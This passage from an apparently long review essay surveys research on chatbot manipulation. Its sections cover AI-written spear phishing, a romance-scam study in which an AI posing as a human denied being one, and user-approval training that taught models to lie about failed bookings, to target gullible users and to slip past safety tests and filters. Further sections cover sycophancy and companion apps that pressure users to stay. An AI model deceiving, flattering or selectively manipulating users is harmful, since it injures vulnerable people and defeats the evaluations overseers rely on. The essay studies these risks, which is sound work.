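Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes varied by country, which one might not expect if a chatbot's influence depends on individual psychology. Differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, but in only 5 of 12 between the UK and US. For example, Indian participants were more willing to make commitments on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their views.

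This might mean that the model's grasp of psychology transfers poorly between cultures, but the comparisons cannot establish that because they combine participants who talked to the model with those who read cards. Suppose 50% of people in one country sign a petition after talking to the model and 40% after reading the cards, while in another country the figures are 30% and 20%. More people sign in the first country, but the model adds ten percentage points in both. Researchers would have to compare this increase across countries to find out whether the model's influence transfers.

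The topics also differed, with Indian participants considering farm subsidies and some British participants considering live facial recognition. The finance cards for India named well-known Indian companies and compared one fund with a bank fixed deposit, a familiar way to save there. Differences in the outcomes could come from the subject, the size of the bonus or who signs up for online studies in each country.

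Even a real difference in influence would not show that the chatbot needed a society-level model, because it might need only a better model of how people in India respond. That would still be a person-level model, though a less generic one. For example, the chatbot could predict that a saver will compare a fund with a fixed deposit without forecasting what banks will do.

Social norms complicate this distinction. A chatbot that warns a user that her family will disapprove of a decision is using knowledge about families in her culture. The warning only has to be believable to influence her, so the chatbot needn't know what her relatives would really do. It would need to know more to get the family to take its side.

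### Fraudulent emails

Phishing is fraud that uses a message disguised as a legitimate one to get the recipient to follow a link or reveal information. Spear phishing adds details about the recipient. The aim is clearly harmful, and researchers can measure a real action by sending people a harmless link and recording who clicks it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, to receive one of four types of email. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The figure was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system produced without help, and 56% when a person could intervene in the AI's work.

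The system based each email on public information about the recipient's work, interests and colleagues, which was accurate and useful for 88% of recipients. The experts sent the same email to everyone in their group, knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers. Each group had only about 25 people, so even a difference of 20 points could have gone unnoticed, and the equal click rates are weak evidence that the individual details added nothing. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails as part of a study, which may have made them more likely to click.

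AI phishing emails had quickly caught up with human ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails designed with human expertise. The two experiments had different participants and emails, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues describe a much larger field experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). They sent AI-written emails to about 7,700 people, using personal information from the web. Recipients were nearly three times as likely to click on personalised messages as on generic ones, according to the security company Phishing Tackle. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) reports that the recipients worked at TU Braunschweig, a German university.

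Personal information serves a different purpose in a fraudulent email than in political persuasion, so this need not conflict with the finding that such information barely improved political persuasion. A voter can judge an argument about tax policy whether or not the chatbot knows her job title. Someone who receives an unexpected email first has to decide whether it is genuine, and a correct reference to her work suggests that it is.

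In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested simulated phishing emails on 180 American workers. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a scale of 0 to 100 and raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they would click, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request arrived through a channel that their workplace wouldn't use for it.

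Francia and colleagues told participants that the emails were fake and asked what they would do, so the answers don't predict behaviour in a real inbox. They do suggest that accurate facts about the recipient and her working life are more useful to the AI than a generic model of people. The most detailed emails also used her relationship with a colleague, so the knowledge required begins to extend to a small group. None of the emails required a model of how the wider economy or the public behaves.

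### A week of friendly messages

In romance-baiting scams, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text message, building trust over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI system could build that trust.

The researchers told volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week as part of a study of online relationships. Only one partner was a person. The other was an AI system that posed as a person and denied being an AI if asked. The researchers restricted both partners to friendly, non-romantic conversation and gave them similar instructions and personas, based on those that scammers use. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

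Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human, and sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as attentive and caring, and one said talking to it was "almost addictive".

The comparison is weaker than it looks from these figures. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have just preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and did the work as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also dropped out, though Gressel and colleagues say the reasons were unrelated to the study.

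The researchers modelled the AI's behaviour on scammers' methods, so it began with a good deal of guidance about people in general. It learned about each participant from the conversation and kept summaries of earlier days, but it sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time. People readily accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. Sustained interest in participants seems to have mattered more than an accurate memory of them.

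Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said workers used ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building or the scam as a whole.

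Senior specialists still handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money. They have to improvise when the victim resists, and the operation also has to run a fake investment platform and launder the proceeds. An AI system can therefore make a large loss more likely with little more than knowledge of the victim, but only because people supply everything else. If it acted alone, it would need a way to receive and keep the money, which would require knowing how banks and the police respond.

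### What researchers can't ethically test

Researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm, so the worst outcomes in these experiments were a bad choice in an imaginary situation, the loss of a small sum of money, a click on a harmless link, or an unwanted app. Results based on these outcomes could overstate or understate a chatbot's ability to manipulate people in seriously harmful ways.

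These experiments could exaggerate the danger because participants give up so little by agreeing. A person who installs an app to please a new friend may still refuse to send that friend £20,000. Also, clicking a link is only the first step in most phishing attacks, and someone who clicks may notice the fraud before entering a password.

They could also understate it, because the same ethical rules keep out the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, and Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. Martin, who is isolated and has had chest pain for a month, might not have qualified for some of these studies. The studies also don't last for months, as many scams do. We can learn what happens to people in such situations only from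 case reports and lawsuits.

The size of each bias is unknown, so nobody can convert a 46% installation rate into a rate of financial ruin. The experiments give much better evidence about the early stage, when a system with a bad aim gains trust or changes a decision, than about how often people would stop before the damage became serious.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers have begun to treat manipulation as a risk to test for before they release a model. King reported in March 2026 that Google DeepMind had recently added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind used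 experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues to test Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also mentioned manipulation or related risks in public documents about their models.

The Google DeepMind threshold doesn't require an AI system to understand society, so it is consistent with the claim that a model of individual psychology can be enough. But it focuses on misuse, so it fits a scammer's chatbot better than a sycophantic one. The European Union's AI Act instead prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Because experiments can't cause such harm, developers have to infer from small effects whether a system is likely to cause it.

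Manipulation is also difficult to detect once a model is in use. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. None of the filters correctly identified any of these conversations, because the individual messages were friendly and contained nothing the filters could recognise as harmful. One of the filters flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain obvious threats and demands.

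## Training experiments on users' approval

In the studies of hidden incentives and fraud, people gave the chatbot its goal. A chatbot could also learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it, if its developer trains it on users' ratings and some users give high ratings to bad advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, by reinforcement learning with simulated users' approval as the reward. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process with the new version.

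| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user longs to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Support for giving in | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants to book something, but the booking system fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure about doing something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | Play down the dangers |
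| A user's political question reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with support for violence |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The original model had rarely behaved this way, except in some of the conversations about risks. In one of those, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The retrained model replied that the patient knew their own body best, which is also what Martin's chatbot tells him about his chest pain. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

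### How approval teaches a system to tell users apart

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This was unrealistic, since many people fighting an addiction would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore divided the users with harmful habits into two groups. "Gameable" users rated encouragement of their habits highly and were described in the chatbot's notes as gullible or dependent on it. The other users preferred sound advice and were described as independent.

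Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage that group's harmful habits and to behave well with everyone else. To demonstrate this, Williams and colleagues gave it the same message from two versions of a chef, one independent and one gullible, who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. The model praised the independent chef for recognising the damage his anger was doing, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

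To see why training can have this result, suppose gameable users rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 5, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and honest advice at 8.

| The chatbot's behaviour | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

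Telling the users apart earns the highest average, though by less than a tenth of a point. The model can learn to do this without planning. Training strengthens whichever replies earn high ratings, so if those replies vary with certain cues, the model learns to respond to the cues.

The cues have to be informative, however. With these ratings, encouraging a user gains 4 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 60%. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to 60%. If half of users are gameable, it only has to be 1.5 times as common.

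In the 2% experiment, the chatbot's notes contained such cues. Williams and colleagues also tried weaker or stranger cues, but in those experiments half of the users were gameable, which made the task much easier. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. In another, the opening messages were identical and the model had to rely on how users answered its first reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

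The result with colours shows that a person-level model may be very simple. Someone's favourite colour doesn't explain why they welcome bad advice, but a correlation between the two was enough to help determine which users the AI would manipulate. In the persuasion experiments, personal information was used to improve arguments, and it barely did so. The training objective here was only the rating that one user would give, with nothing about institutions or public opinion.

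### Whether the model intended it

The researchers wanted to see whether manipulation would emerge, but a company could run the same training just to please its users. It is harder to establish whether the model itself intends anything. Williams and colleagues had one of their models reason in writing before it replied. When a restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction asked about taking a small dose to get through the week, the model's reasoning included the aim of validating his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. The reasoning also presented the drug as a way to protect his job and his self-worth.

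In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers made this as hard as they could. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). But their instructions told the model to keep asking itself why it had each goal, which may have produced motives that played no part in its ordinary replies. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about intent, and the claim about manipulation doesn't depend on one.

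### Safeguards that missed the problem

As a first safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that judged conversations against a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the conversations about harmful habits, filtering removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

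In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. When someone who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that they could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer before buying. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a lie, because the same advice could be sincere.

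Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. The model trained with a user population that was 2% gameable scored about the same as the original model, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the model much safer with the users it had learned to exploit, so a developer relying on those tests could have wrongly concluded that the safeguard worked.

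### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained partly on real users' approval. The update reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

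The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that the memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but found no evidence that it did so in general. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

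Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model largely because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials went well.

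OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the closest parallel to the simulated experiments in a widely used product, but it shows less. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. In its account, OpenAI also did not describe the model singling out vulnerable users or say how many people were harmed. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over GPT-4o make much more serious allegations, but these are not evidence about this reward in particular.

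### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found that people like harmful agreement, so training on their ratings may not discourage it. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had chosen only posts where the community had ruled against the poster.

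Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of such advice. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the crowd had judged them in the wrong, and read one reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the difference between those who received sycophantic replies and those who did not.

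| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participants' own conflicts (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more, rated them as better and, in the experiments that compared only AI replies, were 13% more willing to consult the model again. This supports the simulations' assumption that people can reward a system for advice that makes their judgement worse. A warm, human-sounding tone did not significantly change how far the replies swayed people. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference either, although they trusted it less than one they believed a person had written.

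The chatbot needed only the user's account of the conflict and a tendency to take their side. But the harm was mild, and Cheng and colleagues measured participants' willingness to make amends, not whether they did so. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took a neutral reply as agreement. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism, which could have made one group feel less in the right. In the third experiment, the chatbot had only one side of the story, and some participants may have been right to feel they had done nothing wrong.

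### Training for warmth

A system can also become more sycophantic without any reward for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* that April, retrained five models on real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to sound warmer while keeping their content. The warmer models then gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which describes the larger effects.)

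The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Three of the models stayed about as accurate or improved when they were retrained to sound cold, so retraining itself probably did not cause the gap. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a test of refusals would not have detected their lower accuracy.

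Nobody had trained these models to agree with people or to treat sad users differently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in the human writing LLMs learn from, people are often less honest when they are being kind, so training for one trait can weaken the other. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone alone didn't sway people. Training for a warm tone can still be dangerous because it also changes the content of the answers. A friendlier chatbot might be more likely to agree with Martin, who is lonely and wrongly believes that his chest pain can wait. But no users took part in the *Nature* experiments, so the results show only that the models gave worse answers, not that anyone believed them.

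### When agreement is manipulation

Much sycophancy isn't manipulation. A chatbot that praises a mediocre poem may not harm anyone's reasoning, and one that agrees with a user who is right can be helpful. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise LLMs for users' well-being, distinguishes supporting users emotionally from endorsing their beliefs. Martin's chatbot could sympathise with his fear of doctors and still urge him to see one. According to the paper, training on people's preferences can teach models to confuse the two.

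The false booking confirmations and the advice to the transplant patient clearly meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. The *Science* results are a less clear case, since the chatbot gave an opinion about a quarrel and the participants could disagree. But many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and people who mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent judgement would struggle to resist it.

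### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users are the weakest part of the training experiments. Williams and colleagues instructed the model playing gameable users to reward harmful replies, so they assumed that such people exist. The booking system always failed, and risky choices always turned out well in the short term. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges were too unstable to produce much more harm, so the results provide little evidence about the long exchanges in the Bayesian model of delusional spirals.

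Williams and colleagues reply that even a very small minority of such users would be enough. Their 2% result supports this, provided the system has cues that reliably identify the minority. The *Science* experiments make it plausible that many people reward mildly bad advice. Thanking a chatbot for recommending heroin is far more extreme, and no experiment could ethically measure how many people would do it.

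Real people may also notice what is happening. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' comments, found that some of those who recognised sycophancy stopped confiding in the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. One commenter wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Withdrawing in this way protects users, but it might make the training problem worse, because if people who dislike flattery stop rating personal conversations, more of the remaining ratings come from people who enjoy it.

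A later training experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), again produced a model that targets susceptible users when it can identify them. The paper contrasts this with training in which the model can't identify them, which it describes as usual when developers train chatbots to be empathetic. In theory, a system that can't tell users apart learns whatever suits the average user. This protects the vulnerable minority if most people want honest advice, but if most prefer to hear that they are right, everyone gets the same flattery, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. Giving a chatbot a memory of each user makes susceptible users easier to identify, and so could turn flattery of everyone into flattery targeted at them.

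## Records of how deployed chatbots influence users

Records of ordinary use cover people who started talking to a chatbot for their own reasons, some in the middle of a crisis. The training experiments used simulated users, and the persuasion experiments used volunteers who had little to lose. But developers hold most of the data on ordinary use, and outsiders see only what companies publish or users donate.

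### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's October estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
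| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Only the last row concerns the user's relationship with ChatGPT. The first two describe a state of mind that may have begun long before the conversation.

Even small percentages like these can cover many people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. With 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because of rounding alone, the number could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000.

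Mistakes in detection matter more. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gives no figure for false alarms or missed cases. Suppose that 4 in every 10,000 users really show such signs, and the system flags all 4 but also wrongly flags 3 others. It has judged 99.97% of users correctly, but 3 of the 7 people it flagged (0.07% of users) are false alarms. The true number would then be 320,000. If instead every flag is right but the system misses half of the real cases, the true number is 1.12 million.

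These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. The estimate is compatible with ChatGPT having caused 80,000 cases, if 0.06% of the same people would have shown these signs that week without it, or having prevented 80,000, if 0.08% would have. Adding the three categories together would count some users more than once, and multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total could count the same people repeatedly.

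OpenAI also tested how its models replied in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the October version did so 92% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so 27% is not a typical rate. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o on such conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Developers can evidently change how a chatbot treats a distressed user, but OpenAI's announcement does not report whether the users did any better afterwards.

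### Claude conversations that could distort a user's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions, studied Claude's influence on users by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It looked for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions for them.

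| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The risks were most common in conversations about personal subjects. At least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

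Claude most often put users' grasp of reality at risk by validating what they already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. The false or unfounded beliefs most often concerned what other people thought or felt, for example whether someone's partner was a narcissist. Claude could validate such a diagnosis without having met the partner, because only the user had to find it convincing. Most users sought validation and built on it when they got it, and most of these conversations escalated, much as in the formal model of a user and a sycophantic bot.

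In one group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and appeared to act on them. The consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Most of these users still believed the theories. In another group of similar size, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to a partner or ex-partner, and many immediately regretted it. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in the summaries. These cases are closer than anything in the laboratory experiments to the harmful outcomes that the claim about manipulation requires, and they came from a chatbot that nobody had instructed to persuade.

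The rates are less certain than they look. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this figure would include cases where one rating was "moderate" and the other "severe". The first filter also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But false positives inflate the figures, and because these events are so rare, a few false positives per 10,000 conversations could account for most of the total. The category of severe risk also includes some replies with fabricated information, which can mislead people even if the chatbot has no insight into their psychology.

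Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk had higher approval than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was much lower when users had acted against their values. Users can rate a chatbot down for a mistake they notice, but they remain satisfied if it successfully deceives them. In the same data, risky conversations became more common over the year to late 2025 and rose sharply around June. Anthropic had recently released new models, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

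Martin's evening conversations with his chatbot would be easy to miss in any of these statistics because he isn't psychotic or suicidal. The chatbot's agreement that his chest pain can wait might count as a moderate risk on Anthropic's scale, if the filter kept the conversation. But the harm is that he never makes a doctor's appointment, which no chat log would record.

### Logs from delusional spirals

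Company statistics cover a huge number of people in little detail. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead closely examines the logs of nineteen people who reported psychological harm. Mehta and colleagues used the same people's messages to estimate influence. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About four in five conversations were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model that nine of the participants had used.

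The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and defined 28 kinds of message to look for. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every message, using the three messages before it as context. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three human raters 77.9% of the time.

Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (they put it at more than 80% in their introduction). The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Every participant formed some romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

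After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who tend to have long conversations may also be more likely to become affectionate.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to crises. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. Participants expressed thoughts of violence in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of these cases and encouraged it in 33%, according to the paper's chart, although the paper's text gives 17% for encouragement.

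Gemini's automatic labels were often wrong. Two of the researchers checked every message it had flagged in these two categories, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. Nobody checked every message for the other labels, so their error is harder to judge, and it varies a great deal. Gemini's agreement with the human raters on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance.

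The selection of cases is a bigger limitation. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots and came to no harm. If 70% of GPT-4o's messages to ordinary users also contained flattery, then flattery alone can't explain why these nineteen people became delusional. The explanation would also have to involve something about the people or how long they kept talking.

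In the logs, the chatbots drew on what users told them, and 36.3% of their messages summarised the user's own statements back to them. They also needed plausible material about physics or consciousness, since about half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories. Some messages made predictions about society. One chatbot told a user that he or she would be interviewed, monitored, eventually trusted and "then probably heavily recruited". A system with an accurate model of how institutions treat unsolicited discoveries would have had less reason to write this. The reply was harmful partly because the chatbot either had a poor model of society or disregarded what its model implied.

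The logs can't show whether a chatbot had any model of the user as lonely or grandiose. It may have just continued the conversation in the same style. Mehta and colleagues estimated that chatbots' messages strongly influenced their own later messages, which gives some support to this simpler explanation. By their count, chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. These figures depend on a classifier, and human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional.

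*DelusionEval* (2026) tests how newer chatbots reply when given 677 conversation histories from eighteen users who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of the spirals, so the problem persisted after GPT-4o. The method can show what another chatbot would have written at the same point, but not what the user would have done next. Each history also contains the first chatbot's earlier replies, and a safer model's replies might have kept the conversation from getting that far. A bad reply halfway through a spiral therefore doesn't prove that the model would have started one.

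People who go through a spiral may also describe it differently from those who observe it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) compares 95 first-hand reports with 90 from other people. Delusions appear in 48% of the first-hand reports and 62% of the second-hand ones. Loss of insight, meaning that the person doesn't recognise the belief as a symptom, appears in 22% and 60% respectively. People who still believe what a chatbot told them are unlikely to report it as a harm or donate their logs to a study of harm, so research on volunteers probably misses many of them.

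### Persuasion in ordinary advice

Most conversations are unlike these. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often chatbots use persuasive techniques when somebody just wants information or advice. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into an opening question. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user, so the audit is not a record of real use. For comparison, they collected the most upvoted human replies to the same posts.

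Researchers checked replies for 40 persuasion techniques. All but three of the 7,657 replies from models that had not been told to persuade used at least one, compared with 63.4% of the 372 replies from people. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% for people. People appealed to negative emotions and told stories from their own experience more often than the models did, and only people made threats.

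The near-universal rate is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any helpful answer would count as persuasive on a list that includes logical argument. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, much of this would be rational persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues measured which techniques the replies contained, not whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Their two human annotators agreed less when the average weighted every technique equally than when it gave common techniques more weight, so the figures for rare techniques are less reliable.

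Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the audited replies about mental health but only 19.6% of replies overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common there. When simulated users vented their feelings, the models offered more encouragement and presented themselves more as allies. The models therefore adjusted their approach to an emotional subject or tone without a file on the user or an instruction to do so. This takes only a generic model of people. A kind friend would do the same, and the audit can't distinguish comfort that helps someone from comfort that keeps them away from a doctor.

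### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some products use techniques that are harder to defend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted with a companion for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

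The companion answered with emotional pressure in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It never did so on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the departure would hurt the companion.

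The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Each participant received one of six fixed replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
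| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says that it has one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.6 |

The promise of one more thing kept people chatting by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry, so that they wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Of 250 participants who sent at least one more message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

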